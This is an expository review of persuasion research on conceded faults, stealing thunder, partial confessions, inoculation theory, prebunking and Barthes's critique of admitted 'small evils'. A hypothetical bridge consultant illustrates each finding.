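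People who read about the favourable studies first were more likely to give up their belief than people who read the texts in the opposite order. The share who said afterwards that homeopathy doesn't work was 16 percentage points higher in the first experiment and 15 points higher in the second. Liekefett and Becker suggest that the first rating explains this difference, because people who had just read welcome findings and called the research trustworthy would have to contradict themselves to dismiss the same research a minute later.

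The third experiment supported this explanation. When participants rated the research between the two texts, reading the favourable studies first again raised disbelief, this time by 18 points. Without the rating, the order made no significant difference. The experiment also tested a one-sided message that gave only the scientific consensus, which changed the most minds. Three of the four two-sided versions did significantly worse. The fourth, with the favourable studies first and a rating in between, did not do significantly worse, but this does not show that it worked as well.

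Unlike a decoy concession, these messages mentioned evidence against the speaker's main claim, in the form of studies that favour homeopathy. It is not very surprising that this made the claim less convincing. The texts also answered those studies only indirectly, by pointing to the evidence as a whole, and explaining directly why single studies can mislead might have worked better. Liekefett and Becker still recommend mentioning the favourable studies, partly because it is more honest and partly because a believer is likely to bring them up anyway in a real conversation.

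In the first experiment, people who began with the favourable studies rated their trust in the research at 5.35 on a seven-point scale, against 4.81 for those who began with the consensus. By the end, the two groups' trust ratings were almost the same, although their beliefs about homeopathy differed. Graphs of the data suggested that people who gave up their belief kept trusting the research about as much as before, while those who held on to it trusted the research less once it contradicted their belief. If so, some of the trust gained from welcome news lasted only until the unwelcome claim arrived. Because this pattern was drawn from graphs, it is a weaker finding than the effect of order. The researchers also caution that participants may have changed their answers without changing their private beliefs.

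Findings still differ somewhat on where an admission should go. In other experiments, Xu and Petty found that acknowledging the reader's side at the end of a message made people more open than acknowledging it at the start. But they measured openness, and their message said from the start that it would argue for wearing face masks, so readers knew where the acknowledgement was leading. Neither result establishes a general rule about order.

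### A small blemish after the good news

The best evidence that a trivial admission can help comes from consumer research. In *When Blemishing Leads to Blossoming*, Ein-Gar, Shiv and Tormala (2012) found that people sometimes liked a product more when an otherwise positive description included a small piece of negative information, which they called the blemishing effect. In one of their examples, people considered hiking boots with several attractive features, and some also learned that the boots came in only two colours. The four studies included laboratory and field tests.

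The effect appeared only when the negative detail came after the positive ones and people were putting little effort into processing the information. Shiv, quoted by Stanford University's business school, added that the negative detail has to be minor. The researchers' explanation was that someone who isn't thinking hard forms a favourable first impression, and a weak drawback that follows makes the good points stand out by contrast. On this explanation, people like the product more but don't necessarily think the seller is more honest.

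If the blemishing effect works that way, the consultant made his admission too early. He mentioned the new bridge's ugliness before the councillors had heard anything good about it. To use the effect, he should have described sixty years of safe crossings first. Even then, the admission would be more likely to sway a resident who was half listening than a councillor going through the costs line by line. It would work mainly on people whose guard was already down, and it is doubtful whether it would lower anyone's guard.

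Direct replications of the effect are hard to find, so the evidence for it comes mainly from the original four studies. Shoham, Moldovan and Steinhart report a related result with online reviews in *Positively Useless*. Adding an irrelevant negative review to a set of positive ones made people prefer the product more, but an equally irrelevant review had no such benefit when it carried five stars instead of one. Their explanation was that the negative review made people feel their information was more complete. This differs from the contrast that Ein-Gar and colleagues proposed and is closer to the council's mistake of taking one admitted drawback as a sign that there are no others. Buyers had little reason to feel better informed, because the irrelevant review contained almost no information about the product. However, the review came from another customer, and people might react differently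 when a seller criticises his own product.

### How much the choice matters

O'Keefe and Hoeken reanalysed 30 meta-analyses to find out how much a persuader's choice of message form matters. Each meta-analysis examined a different choice, such as whether to tell a story, use humour or stress gains instead of losses. Together they covered 1,149 studies and 280,591 participants. For each choice, O'Keefe and Hoeken calculated the average effect and a 95% prediction interval, the range in which the effect in a new, similar study would probably fall. A confidence interval gives a range only for the average effect, so a researcher can be confident that one form does better on average but have little idea which will do better in the next study.

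Of the 30 averages, the typical one was a correlation of about 0.10. The average comparing two-sided with one-sided messages, from O'Keefe's 107 studies, was the closest to zero.

| Choice of message | Average effect | 95% prediction interval |
|---|---|---|
| Two-sided rather than one-sided | −0.002 | −0.277 to 0.273 |
| Stressing gains rather than losses | 0.016 | −0.149 to 0.180 |
| Strong rather than weak arguments | 0.190 | −0.084 to 0.437 |
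| More rather than less evidence | 0.225 | 0.040 to 0.395 |
| Disrupt-then-reframe rather than reframe only | 0.287 | 0.225 to 0.347 |

The interval in the first row is wide. On the same scale as before, with half of all listeners agreeing overall, a new study might show 64% agreeing after the two-sided message and 36% after the one-sided one, or roughly the reverse. Mentioning the other side may therefore matter in a given case even though the average effect is zero, but a speaker who knows only that he plans to mention it can't tell whether it will help him.

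Specifying the circumstances, such as whether the speaker answers the objection, usually doesn't make the direction of the effect predictable. O'Keefe and Hoeken calculated average effects under particular conditions, wherever at least ten studies shared one. The averages rose a little in the most favourable conditions. But of the 52 averages that were statistically significant under a single condition, 49 still had prediction intervals that ran from negative to positive. Adding a second condition didn't solve the problem. Answering the objections you raise is reasonable advice on average, but nobody can promise the consultant that it will work on this council.

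All these figures compare two versions of a message, so a small difference doesn't mean that either version is weak. In the Army's experiment, both talks changed many soldiers' minds, but there was no overall difference between them. The studies also measured beliefs, attitudes, intentions and behaviour, which is not quite the same as measuring whether people had stopped checking. A concession could leave the council's overall support for the new bridge unchanged and still make a councillor less likely to ask where the sixty-year figure came from.

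Only the last two choices in the table, disrupt-then-reframe and giving more evidence, had intervals that stayed above zero. Disrupt-then-reframe is a sales script in which the seller says something confusing, such as giving a price in pennies, and then quickly offers a reason to buy. A consultant who has checked his figures is more likely to persuade the council with more evidence than with any remark about the bridge's looks, and the evidence also gives the council something to examine.

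## Does confessing a fault first protect the person who confesses?

Suppose the consultant's first report gave the wrong date for the bridge's last inspection, and he hears that the local paper will report the mistake on Friday. He can tell the council himself on Wednesday, or say nothing and hope no councillor reads the paper. Trial lawyers often face this choice, and many tell the jury the most damaging facts about their own client before the other side can, a tactic called stealing thunder. Unlike a decoy concession, it usually means confessing whatever the opponent has found, which may be serious.

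*Immunity to the Persuasion Tactic "Stealing Thunder"* (Weimann-Saks, 2013, in Hebrew) lists several good reasons to expect confessing first to fail. What people learn first about someone tends to influence how they interpret what they learn later. If an accusation follows the confession, the jury hears the damaging fact twice. The confession also removes doubt about that fact, which is why Jewish law treats a litigant's admission as equal to a hundred witnesses.

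### The mock trials

Williams, Bourgeois and Croyle (1993) ran the first experiments on this question in *The Effects of Stealing Thunder in Criminal and Civil Trials*. In one, 257 students read or heard one of three versions of a criminal assault trial. In the first version, nobody mentioned damaging evidence about the defendant. In the second, the prosecutor brought it up. In the third, the defence attorney brought it up and the prosecutor repeated it. In another experiment, 148 students heard a civil negligence trial in which the damaging evidence concerned the plaintiff's main witness, and in the third version the witness disclosed it himself.

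In both trials, the evidence did significantly less harm when the side it hurt disclosed it first. According to Kotowski's *Persuasion through the Revelation of Self-Incriminating Information* (2004), the researchers measured credibility by averaging ratings of how trustworthy, prepared and convincing the speaker seemed. A path analysis, which estimates how far one measured variable accounts for the link between two others, suggested that disclosure changed verdicts by raising credibility.

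Kotowski reports a common pattern across studies in courtroom and political settings. Speakers did best when the bad news never came out, worse when they disclosed it themselves, and worst when someone else did. Confessing first therefore protects a speaker if the fault would have come out anyway, but leaves him worse off if it would have stayed secret.

A purely selfish speaker should therefore confess only if exposure is likely enough. Suppose a jury would convict 40% of the time if it never heard a damaging piece of evidence, 50% if the defence disclosed it and 60% if the prosecutor did. If the chance of exposure is p, silence leads to conviction 40 + 20p per cent of the time, so confessing is better only when p is above one half. A defence lawyer who knows that the prosecutor has the evidence should disclose it. A selfish consultant whose wrong date is in an appendix that nobody reads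 should keep quiet, though an honest one would admit the error whatever the chance of exposure.

A confession tells an audience more when the fault would probably have stayed hidden. *Disclosure and identification information increase the benefits of stealing thunder* (Vaughan-Johnston, Guyer and colleagues, 2024) cites work by Krylova and colleagues in which people judged confessors more credible when a third party was unlikely to have found them out. Kotowski's experiment with 180 students suggests that audiences may not always take this into account. He told some readers that another person could reveal the speaker's fault, expecting them to trust the confession less, but this made no significant difference to the speaker's credibility in his courtroom and workplace-style scenarios.

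The evidence from personal relationships is weaker than the evidence from mock trials. In an unpublished study by Zablocki, a woman working with the experimenter flirted with male participants and asked them out. Kotowski reports that 70% agreed to a date when she told them herself that she had a sexually transmitted infection, 50% when they found out another way, and 60% when they never learned of it. But Weimann-Saks notes that the sample was small and the differences were not statistically significant. She describes two other dating studies, one about a former alcoholic and one about HIV, that also found no significant advantage in telling first. In Kathrine Williams's *The Effects of Prior Knowledge and Stealing Thunder on Interpersonal Social Attraction* (2011), 120 people met a woman face to face and heard bad news about her from the woman herself, from the experimenter or not at all.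 The results mostly went against Williams's hypotheses. She thought poor execution and unreliable measures might be the reason.

### Honest speaker, milder news or old news

Researchers have offered three main explanations for the courtroom effect. Jurors may trust the person who confesses and so believe the rest of his case. They may decide that the evidence is less serious than it sounds. Or they may value the evidence less because it is no longer secret, just as people tend to value scarce things more.

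Kipling Williams, who led the 1993 experiments, gave the first two explanations together in Purdue News' *Prof explains courtroom persuasion strategies, trial tactics* (2005). He said that disclosing an old conviction makes the attorney and client look honest, and leads jurors to think the news can't be so bad if the attorney is willing to mention it. The second inference is reasonable if the attorney could have kept quiet, but the attorney's willingness to mention the conviction shows very little about how bad it is if the prosecutor was about to read it out anyway.

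Dolnik, Case and Williams (2003), in *Stealing thunder as a courtroom tactic revisited*, tried to separate the explanations. Their case concerned a road accident. In one version the driver admitted having a couple of drinks beforehand and added an excuse, that he had not had enough to become intoxicated. Lawyers often assume that the excuse is what makes the tactic work, since whoever speaks first can choose how to describe the facts. But the disclosure helped the driver even without it. (Later writers disagree about whether it added anything. Kotowski says that it made the tactic more effective, and Weimann-Saks says that the tactic sometimes worked better without it.)

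Mock jurors who heard the confession interpreted the evidence as less damaging, which supports the second explanation. The experiment did not support the first, that confessing works by making the speaker more credible. Kotowski reports that Dolnik and colleagues statistically held constant how credible jurors found the speaker. If the first explanation were right, the advantage of confessing should have shrunk significantly, but it didn't.

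Kotowski thought this test was inadequate, partly because credibility combines expertise with trustworthiness, so two speakers could get the same overall score for different reasons. That is a fair worry in principle, but in his own data expertise and trustworthiness were so closely related (correlations of 0.88 to 0.99) that he ended up treating them as one. He also objected that several mechanisms might operate at once, so some of the effect would remain after accounting for credibility. That is true, but the test as he describes it checked only whether the effect became smaller, which it should have if credibility were even one of the mechanisms. His stronger objection was that neither the 1993 paper nor the 2003 one showed that its credibility scale was reliable, since an unreliable scale can hide a mechanism that exists.

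Studies give the old-news explanation mixed support. One version says that damaging evidence loses its value because the jury hears it from both sides. The tactic should then work less well when the prosecutor never repeats the evidence, but Dolnik and colleagues found that it worked either way. Evidence might still seem less valuable as soon as the person it harms reveals it. In an unpublished study that Weimann-Saks describes, journalists found a story about a politician who had withheld money meant for needy children less interesting when he had revealed it himself. In a related study by the same researchers, however, participants wrote longer articles when he had confessed than when they had discovered the fact in a chart, perhaps because a politician's confession is itself newsworthy.

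The milder-news and honest-speaker explanations could both be partly right. Someone who thinks the driver is honest has a reason to believe his account of how much he drank, and so to think the drinking less serious. The milder-news explanation has more direct support, because Dolnik and colleagues found that jurors' view of the evidence itself had changed.

### Jurors who think hard

Howard, Brewer and Williams (2006), in *How Processing Resources Shape the Influence of Stealing Thunder on Mock-Juror Verdicts*, tested whether the effect of stealing thunder depends on how carefully jurors think. They used the same three kinds of trial, but under conditions that let some mock jurors think carefully and others only superficially. Stealing thunder made guilty verdicts less likely only among the jurors limited to superficial thought. These jurors seemed to find the source more credible for having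 disclosed the evidence, and to use that credibility as a shortcut when judging his arguments.

This result makes credibility a plausible explanation again, at least for jurors who are not thinking hard. It resembles the finding that a small blemish made a product more appealing only to people who were paying little attention. It also suggests that a confession is a poor way to win over someone who is already judging a weak case critically. But the comparison can't show that confessions have no effect on careful jurors, since a smaller effect might have gone undetected.

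Weimann-Saks tested the tactic by giving the road accident case to 25 retired judges and 103 other retirees with similar education. The non-judges rated the defendant on a ten-point measure of how they felt about him, including his remorse and their sympathy for him. They scored him 7.0 when he confessed first and 4.7 when the prosecution revealed the evidence. The judges' scores did not differ significantly. Weimann-Saks suggests that judges think harder about evidence and have often seen lawyers use the tactic, but the study doesn't separate the two explanations.

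Her evidence for a difference between judges and others is also weaker than it looks. Only 12 or 13 judges read each version, so the study could have missed a moderate effect. The crucial test was whether confessing helped more with non-judges than with judges. The article reports a p-value below 0.01 for this test, but the test statistic it gives (F = 3.75) corresponds to a p-value of about 0.06. The more instructive result may be that the confession made non-judges feel much more kindly towards the defendant but had no significant effect on either group's combined score for guilt and years in prison.

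### When someone calls it a tactic

If stealing thunder works because jurors take it as spontaneous honesty, it should stop working once they see it as a strategy. Dolnik and colleagues tested this by having the opposing lawyer tell mock jurors that the defence had used the tactic on them, and it was no longer effective. *Weathering the crisis*, a study of organisations that announce their own crises before the media do, similarly found that announcing first helped when participants were not explicitly aware that the organisation was trying to persuade them.

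Both results fit the idea that persuasion knowledge helps only people who think of it at the right moment. The opposing lawyer's remark reminds the juror in time, but it doesn't show whether this confession was sincere. The same remark would work just as well against a driver who would have confessed whether or not the prosecutor knew, so a lawyer can also use such remarks as a persuasion tactic. The juror needs to find out whether the driver knew the evidence was coming.

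Weimann-Saks reports that in earlier experiments, confessing helped the defence whether it did so early or late in the trial, as long as the prosecution had not yet raised the evidence. Confessing afterwards did not help. By then, a confession is weak evidence of honesty, because a dishonest person who had been caught would say much the same thing.

### Companies, politicians and employees

Weimann-Saks describes an experiment by Arpan and Roskos-Ewoldsen (2005) in which participants read that a Pepsi drink caused illness. They found Pepsi more credible when the company had announced this itself. She also describes a comparison of press coverage of scandals involving Eliot Spitzer, David Paterson, Tiger Woods and David Letterman. Those who told their own story first got less coverage, and it was kinder. The four scandals differ in too many ways to show that confessing first caused this, but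 the result agrees with the experiments.

The benefit of confessing first may depend on the company's existing reputation. *Softening the blow* (Fennis and Stroebe, 2013) reports three experiments comparing companies that disclosed bad news about themselves with companies whose bad news came from a third party. When a company had a poor reputation, disclosing the news itself led consumers to trust it more, evaluate it more favourably and choose its products more often. Perceived trustworthiness explained the effects on consumers' judgments. For well-regarded companies, the source of the news made no difference.

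Bayes' rule explains part of this. With the likelihood ratio of 2 from the bridge example, an admission should raise the chance that a company is honest from 30% to 46%, but only from 90% to about 95%. A well-regarded company therefore has little trust left to gain. In these experiments, such a company apparently lost no more trust by being caught than by confessing, although one might have expected being caught to reduce trust in it.

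Vaughan-Johnston and colleagues looked at what the confessor should say. In their main experiment, 201 Canadian students read about Brian Wallace, an invented politician who campaigned against corruption and whose team had accepted money from a prohibited donor. A committee revealed the donation in one version, and Brian revealed it himself in the others. In some of his confessions, he also gave his reasons for confessing (he didn't want to break the public's trust, and dishonesty is unjust) or explained that he and his team had found the donation through an extensive investigation. He returned the money in every version.

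| How readers learned of the donation | Trustworthiness (1–9) |
|---|---|
| The committee revealed it | 3.76 |
| Brian confessed | 4.75 |
| Brian confessed and said why | 5.63 |
| Brian confessed and said how he found it | 5.73 |

The researchers then combined this experiment with five others, for a total of 1,573 participants, because not every individual experiment showed every benefit. Some of the others featured a doctor who had neglected a patient. In the combined data, transgressors who confessed without an explanation seemed more trustworthy, credible and expert than those exposed by a third party. Explaining the confession made them seem even more trustworthy and credible, but not more expert. Giving both explanations was no better than giving one.

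Readers in every version knew about the mistake, so the gain in perceived expertise doesn't account for how much less competent the mistake may have made the speaker look. The researchers found the larger trust scores encouraging for people who want to be open before they have all the facts. The scores are less encouraging for audiences. Any politician can easily say "I am telling you this because you deserve the truth", and the students rewarded that sentence about as much as an account of an investigation, which a journalist could at least check.

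In *Should I admit my wrongdoings?*, Guchait, Guzzo and colleagues (2023) found that hospitality managers gave employees better performance evaluations when the employees had raised their own mistakes first. Among these employees, those who accepted responsibility got better evaluations than those who blamed others.

### Confessing only some of it

People can also confess to only part of what they did. Peer, Acquisti and Shalvi (2014), in *"I Cheated, but Only a Little"*, paid people according to how many coin tosses they said they had predicted correctly, which gave them a chance to cheat, and then invited them to confess. Many who confessed admitted only part of their cheating, especially those who had cheated as much as they could. They correctly expected a partial confession to be more believable than no confession. But they didn't expect to feel worse afterwards, and they felt worse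 than both the people who confessed everything and those who confessed nothing.

A partial confession resembles a decoy concession, but the speaker admits to part of the real fault instead of a different, more trivial one. The confession can be believable without making the remaining claim plausible. Suppose someone says he predicted ten coin tosses out of ten, then admits it was really nine. The chance of guessing all ten correctly is 1 in 1,024, and the chance of guessing exactly nine is about 1 in 100. His new claim is still very doubtful, but a listener who thinks "at least he owned up" may not question it. Similarly, if the consultant admits that the bridge might last fifty-eight years instead of sixty, he looks careful even though he still hasn't checked the figure.

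### A blunder by someone competent

A fault can also make an able person more likable without any confession. For *The Effect of a Pratfall on Increasing Interpersonal Attractiveness* (1966), Aronson, Willerman and Floyd played male students a tape of someone trying out for a college quiz team. He answered 92% of the difficult questions correctly on some tapes and 30% on others, and at the end of some tapes he spilled coffee on himself. The spill made students like the brilliant candidate more and the mediocre candidate less. The researchers' explanation was that a very able person can seem distant and a blunder makes him seem more human, whereas a mediocre person doesn't seem distant to begin with.

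Later experiments found the pratfall effect only in some audiences. Helmreich, Aronson and LeFan (1970) found that a blunder made a competent man more attractive to men with average self-esteem, but less attractive to men with high or low self-esteem. Deaux (1972) found the effect among men, while women tended to prefer the person who hadn't blundered. A speaker therefore can't count on the effect with a mixed audience such as a town council.

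Unlike stealing thunder, spilling coffee also disclosed nothing the candidate could have hidden, so it gave the students no new evidence of his honesty. Before the accident, his answers had already shown them how good he was at the quiz. A slip could help the consultant in this way only if he had first shown the council that he is good at forecasting how long bridges last, and a wrong inspection date is closer to a wrong quiz answer than to spilled coffee.

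## Can a small dose of criticism protect a claim from larger criticism?

A person who confesses a fault first is trying to limit the damage from that fault. Around 1960, the psychologist William McGuire began to study whether a small criticism could do more, by helping people keep a belief when they later met much stronger arguments against it. He called the process inoculation, after the way a vaccine prepares the body for a virus. The French critic Roland Barthes had already used the same comparison in the 1950s for his view that institutions admit their small evils so that the public will put up with the large ones. Either process could protect the consultant's claim, McGuire's by putting people on guard against critics and Barthes's by reassuring them.

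### A weakened attack and its answer

Cultural truisms are beliefs so widely shared that hardly anyone questions them, such as the belief that people should brush their teeth after every meal. McGuire (1961), in *The Effectiveness of Supportive and Refutational Defenses in Immunizing and Restoring Beliefs*, argued that people avoid arguments against what they believe, so they become very sure of a truism without having to defend it. He compared them to someone raised in a germ-free environment. Giving them more reasons for the belief does little to protect it, because they find the belief obvious and pay the reasons little attention.

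One of his treatments concerned the belief that everyone should see a doctor once a year. It began by telling readers that the belief was obviously true but that people sometimes made misguided attacks on it. This is the threat, which makes readers realise that the belief can be challenged. The message then presented a weakened attack by briefly mentioning two objections, including that yearly visits would swamp medical facilities. The rest refuted both objections in detail. A reader who later meets a strong attack should resist it partly because she knows some of the answers, and partly because the threat has prompted her to look for her own reasons to hold the belief.

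The threat may provide some of this protection even without a refutation. Wood and Quinn (2003), in *Forewarned and Forearmed*, describe Benoit's review of 12 studies, in which people warned that a persuasive message was coming were less persuaded by it. They also cite reviewers who thought the effect varied widely with the kind of warning.

### McGuire's experiments and a replication

*Sixty Years Later* (Fransen, Mollen and colleagues, 2023) describes the first inoculation experiment, which McGuire and Papageorgis published in 1961. Students read essays about truisms that either raised and refuted objections or only gave supporting reasons. A few days later, they read strong attacks on the same truisms. Their beliefs changed least on the truisms for which they had read refutations. McGuire and Papageorgis reported too few statistics for later researchers to calculate the exact size of the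 effect.

McGuire published the full averages in a follow-up the same year. He told 168 students at the University of Illinois that they were helping to develop a test of analytic thinking, and had them underline the crucial clause in each paragraph of several 600-word messages about health. Some messages defended a truism and others attacked it. The students then rated how far they agreed with each truism on a 15-point scale. Without any messages, the average rating was 12.44. The table shows the average ratings after an attack for students who had read the defence first.

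| Defence before the attack | Attack used the refuted arguments | Attack used new arguments |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.94 | 9.94 |
| Supporting reasons only | – | 10.54 |
| Refutation only | 12.16 | 9.96 |
| Refutation and supporting reasons | 11.51 | 11.25 |

The attack alone lowered belief by 2.5 points. Refuting the same arguments beforehand prevented almost nine-tenths of that drop, but refutation alone did nothing against new arguments. Adding supporting reasons to the refutation prevented about half of the drop from new arguments, although supporting reasons alone had made no significant difference. McGuire proposed that the refutation made students want support for their belief, and the supporting reasons provided it. Students who got both also read twice as much in defence of the belief, so they had more material to draw on. The comparison with vaccines is imperfect, because the defences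 worked about equally well when students read them after the attack.

Fransen and colleagues repeated the first experiment with 679 students at Dutch universities and two truisms, about the benefits of antibiotics and the importance of investing in education. The students read an inoculation message, a supportive message or nothing, and then read an attack two to seven days later. On the same 15-point scale, average belief fell by 1.40 points after inoculation, 2.40 after the supportive message and 2.22 with no earlier message. The results for education followed the expected pattern, but for antibiotics the inoculated group did not differ significantly from the group that had read nothing first.

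These figures slightly overstate the protection. The researchers first measured belief after the treatment, when the inoculated students already scored slightly lower than the others, so their smaller drop partly reflects a lower starting point. After the attack, the inoculated students averaged 11.51 and the untreated students 10.91, a difference of 0.60 points, compared with a difference of 0.82 between the drops. The researchers also excluded anyone whose belief had fallen below 10 before the attack. If reading objections had badly shaken some students' belief, this rule would have removed the students for whom inoculation had worked worst.

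The replication also shows how much the theory depends on the belief being a truism. In a pilot test, none of McGuire's original truisms still counted as one by his standard, with average ratings between 6.25 and 11.73. McGuire doubted that his results would carry over to controversial beliefs. People who know that others disagree with them already have a reason to collect supporting arguments, so he expected supportive messages to work better on them than on students who had never questioned the value of brushing their teeth.

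### Attacks that nobody mentioned

Two earlier studies had found that refutation gave strong protection against new arguments, so McGuire had not expected it to fail against them. Those studies had left gaps of two days and a week between the defence and the attack, whereas his students read the attack straight after the defence. He suggested that people with no practice in defending a truism need time to find their own reasons for it. On this account, protection against new arguments should grow at first and then fade as people lose interest in defending the belief. The explanation is plausible, but he proposed it after seeing the results.

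Protection can spread to other topics. In *Examining the “Blanket of Protection” Conferred by Inoculation* (2016), the researchers inoculated people on one topic and attacked their attitudes on three others. On two of the three, inoculated people felt more threatened, argued back more and changed their attitudes less than people who had not been inoculated. Arguing back seemed to account for most of the protection.

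A persuader could use this to protect a weak claim. Suppose the council has already voted for the new bridge, and the consultant warns its members that critics will say the bridge is ugly and spoils the town, then explains why those critics are wrong. Over the next few days, the councillors think of more reasons to be pleased with their vote. When an engineer asks where the sixty-year figure came from, they may be more inclined to argue with her than to check it, even though the consultant never mentioned the figure.

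Inoculation requires more than a decoy concession. It protects a belief that people already hold, and the council was still undecided when the consultant first spoke. He also admitted the ugliness without warning of any attack or answering the criticism. McGuire's results are therefore weak evidence that an ordinary decoy would protect the sixty-year figure. They are more relevant to the consultant's supporters, who already agree with him and might need preparation for an argument with their neighbours.

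The treatment does not depend on whether the belief is true. At the end of each session, McGuire told his students that he had written the messages without regard to the evidence and that they should not believe any of them. One of the truisms he protected was that everyone should have a chest X-ray each year to check for tuberculosis. Doctors have since stopped recommending this for healthy people, and someone who had learned to resist objections to yearly X-rays would have been slower to accept the better advice.

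### How large the protection is, and how long it lasts

Banas and Rains combined 54 tests of inoculation in their 2010 meta-analysis. Inoculated people resisted attacks better than untreated people, by about 0.43 standard deviations (a standard deviation is the typical spread of people's scores), and better than people who had read supportive messages, by about 0.22. The Dutch replication found about the same difference between inoculated and untreated people, and Fransen and colleagues estimate that the difference was roughly twice as large in the original experiment. The meta-analysis includes none of McGuire's own studies, because he reported too little about them.

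The meta-analysis gave less support to McGuire's account of why inoculation works. Banas and Rains found no significant increase in resistance when people felt more threatened, although in his account threat motivates people to resist. They also found no sign that protection grows before it fades. It was about as strong after a moderate delay as immediately, and it weakened after about two weeks.

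*Pre-Bunking and Debunking* (Hammel, 2025), a review from a university laboratory, also reports that resistance almost always weakens after about two weeks. Larger experiments suggest it can last longer. *Psychological Booster Shots Targeting Memory Increase Long-Term Resistance Against Misinformation* (Maertens and colleagues, 2025) describes five preregistered experiments with 11,759 participants. Inoculation by text or video could still work after a month, while the effect of games seemed to fade faster. Reminders that refreshed people's memory of the treatment slowed the decline. If the same holds for a persuader's supporters, he would need to keep repeating the warning, which would also give them more chances to notice what he leaves out.

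### Better judgement or more suspicion?

Much recent research concerns prebunking, which often teaches people to recognise the techniques of misinformation, such as emotional language or fake experts, before they meet it. Fransen and colleagues argue that this differs from McGuire's treatment because his messages always concerned the belief under attack and prompted people to think of reasons for it. Someone who has learned to spot a fake expert may recognise a misleading video about vaccines but still have no better reason to trust vaccines.

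Teaching people about persuasion techniques may also make them distrust honest messages. Suppose a woman sees ten true headlines and ten false ones, and believes eight of the true ones and five of the false ones. After a prebunking game, she believes only three of the false ones. If she still believes eight of the true ones, her ability to tell them apart, which researchers call discernment, has improved. If she now believes only six, she has become more doubtful of both kinds by the same amount. An experiment that showed her only false headlines would record the same improvement in either case.

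In *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News*, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023) argued that this had misled researchers. They reanalysed earlier experiments on two games, *Bad News* and *Go Viral!*, with separate measures of how well people tell true news from false and how readily they call any news false. Playing the games made people more likely to call news false, whether or not it was, but no better at telling true news from false.

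Simchon and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion in *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation* (2025). They made the same separation across 33 experiments with about 37,000 participants, and found that inoculation improved discernment without making people more suspicious overall. This is better evidence about inoculation in general because it covers many more people and kinds of treatment. It doesn't show that every game works, since an average can be positive even if some treatments only raise suspicion. Lewandowsky and van der Linden, who co-wrote the paper, have helped develop inoculation treatments, so an independent analysis would be useful.

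The result must also depend on the messages that people judge. Learning to notice emotional language helps people tell true messages from false ones if the false ones use it more often. When both use it equally, noticing it will mostly make people more suspicious. Learning to distrust "I'll be straight with you" would mostly have that effect on a councillor, since the honest engineer might say it too.

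### Barthes and the margarine

Barthes set out his version of inoculation in "Operation Margarine", a short essay in *Mythologies*. It begins with a pattern he saw in films, novels and plays, in which the author shows at length the pettiness and injustice of an institution he wants to defend, then rescues it at the last moment. *From Here to Eternity* depicts army officers as tyrants and puts a likeable, ordinary man under their command, but according to Barthes the audience leaves with a picture of a triumphant army that one cannot help being loyal to. He thought Graham Greene's play *The Living Room* did the same for the Church, by showing the damage done by its bigots and then hinting that its harsh rules can still save the people they hurt.

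The margarine example comes from advertisements for a brand called Astra. Each one opened with someone horrified at the idea of cooking with margarine, who then discovered that it was tasty, digestible and cheap. The moral was that the customer had got rid of an expensive prejudice. Barthes thought that people learn to overlook the army's brutality in the same way, by deciding that it matters little compared with what the army provides. He wrote that "a little 'confessed' evil saves one from acknowledging a lot of hidden evil."

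In the book's closing essay, Barthes defines inoculation as admitting an institution's accidental evil in order to conceal its principal one. He thought this was fairly new, because a hundred years earlier the French middle class would not have admitted any fault in its institutions. He also thought the admission changes how people see their own anger. When a film shows a soldier's revolt as natural and forgivable, the viewer recognises his own revolt and gets over it.

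This is close to what a decoy concession does. The consultant's admission makes him seem honest and his account complete, but Barthes's institutions also persuade people that faults are normal and that they should accept them. A construction firm could do this with a film in which the foremen are bullies and the plans change every week, but which ends with children crossing the finished bridge. The audience might conclude that bridges are worth the trouble without wondering how long this one will last.

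Barthes relies on his own interpretation of these works and gives no evidence of what audiences thought. Some people may well have left *From Here to Eternity* with a lower opinion of the army. His argument also depends on knowing which evil is the principal one. Someone who thinks bullying officers are the worst thing about the army would see the film as a full confession. If a critic treats denials as concealment and admissions as a cleverer kind of concealment, no institution could count as honest. Barthes's definition avoids this problem only if the critic can say what the institution is hiding, as one can with the consultant and the brochure.

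### Has anyone tested Barthes's version?

McGuire and Barthes both predict that an institution's supporters will keep their belief when a serious criticism arrives, but for different reasons. On McGuire's account, the earlier criticism should make them argue back more, while on Barthes's they should argue back less, because they have already accepted that the institution has faults and see the new one as more of the same. Measuring only whether people kept their belief therefore can't show which explanation is right. The 2016 study of untreated topics found that participants argued back more, as McGuire would predict, but they had received McGuire's kind of treatment.

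Research on campaigns and companies has mostly tested that kind of treatment too. *Inoculation in Political Campaign Communication* (Pfau and Burgoon, 1988) found that messages preparing voters for attacks on their candidate made the attacks less effective. Fransen and colleagues note that the study measured attitudes only after the attack, so the messages may simply have made voters like the candidate more before it. Burgoon, Pfau and Birk (1995) found that a company's advertisements on public issues could help people who agreed with the company keep their attitudes after hearing the other side. Neither study tested whether admitting a minor fault makes people overlook a major one.

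The experiments on stealing thunder come closer, since a company with a poor reputation gained trust by disclosing its own bad news. But participants judged the company after learning of the fault it had disclosed, while Barthes's claim is about a different fault that remains undisclosed. None of the other experiments on confessions and two-sided messages described so far tests his claim directly either.

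A direct test would give each person one of three accounts of an institution. In the first, no faults are mentioned; in the second, the institution admits a minor fault and offers no defence; in the third, it refutes an accusation of a minor fault. Some time later, everyone would learn about the same serious fault. If Barthes is right, people who read the admission should keep more of their support for the institution, raise fewer objections and be less likely to ask for more information than people who read about no faults.

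Messages that raise objections without answering them are slightly less persuasive on average, but the studies that found this usually measured opinions right after the message. McGuire found that such early measurements are a poor guide to how well a belief will survive an attack. Supporting reasons strengthened his students' beliefs the most at first and protected them the least. An admission could similarly lose the consultant a little support on the day and still help him when someone questions the sixty-year figure.

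## How do warmth and flattery change what people accept?

A speaker can win trust without admitting a fault. The consultant could tell the councillors that he grew up in a town like theirs and admires how closely they read the reports. These remarks are unrelated to bridges and he risks nothing by making them, so they give the council much less to reason from than an admission would. People respond to them anyway, partly because they care about a speaker's intentions and have few other ways to learn them.

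### Intent first, then ability

According to Fiske, Cuddy and Glick, in *Universal dimensions of social cognition* (2007), a social animal that meets another must immediately judge the other's intentions, and then its ability to act on them. In people, these become judgements of warmth and competence. It makes sense to judge warmth first, because a person's intentions determine whether their ability is useful or dangerous to us. A consultant who wanted to mislead the council could do more harm if he were skilled, since he would know which figures nobody checks.

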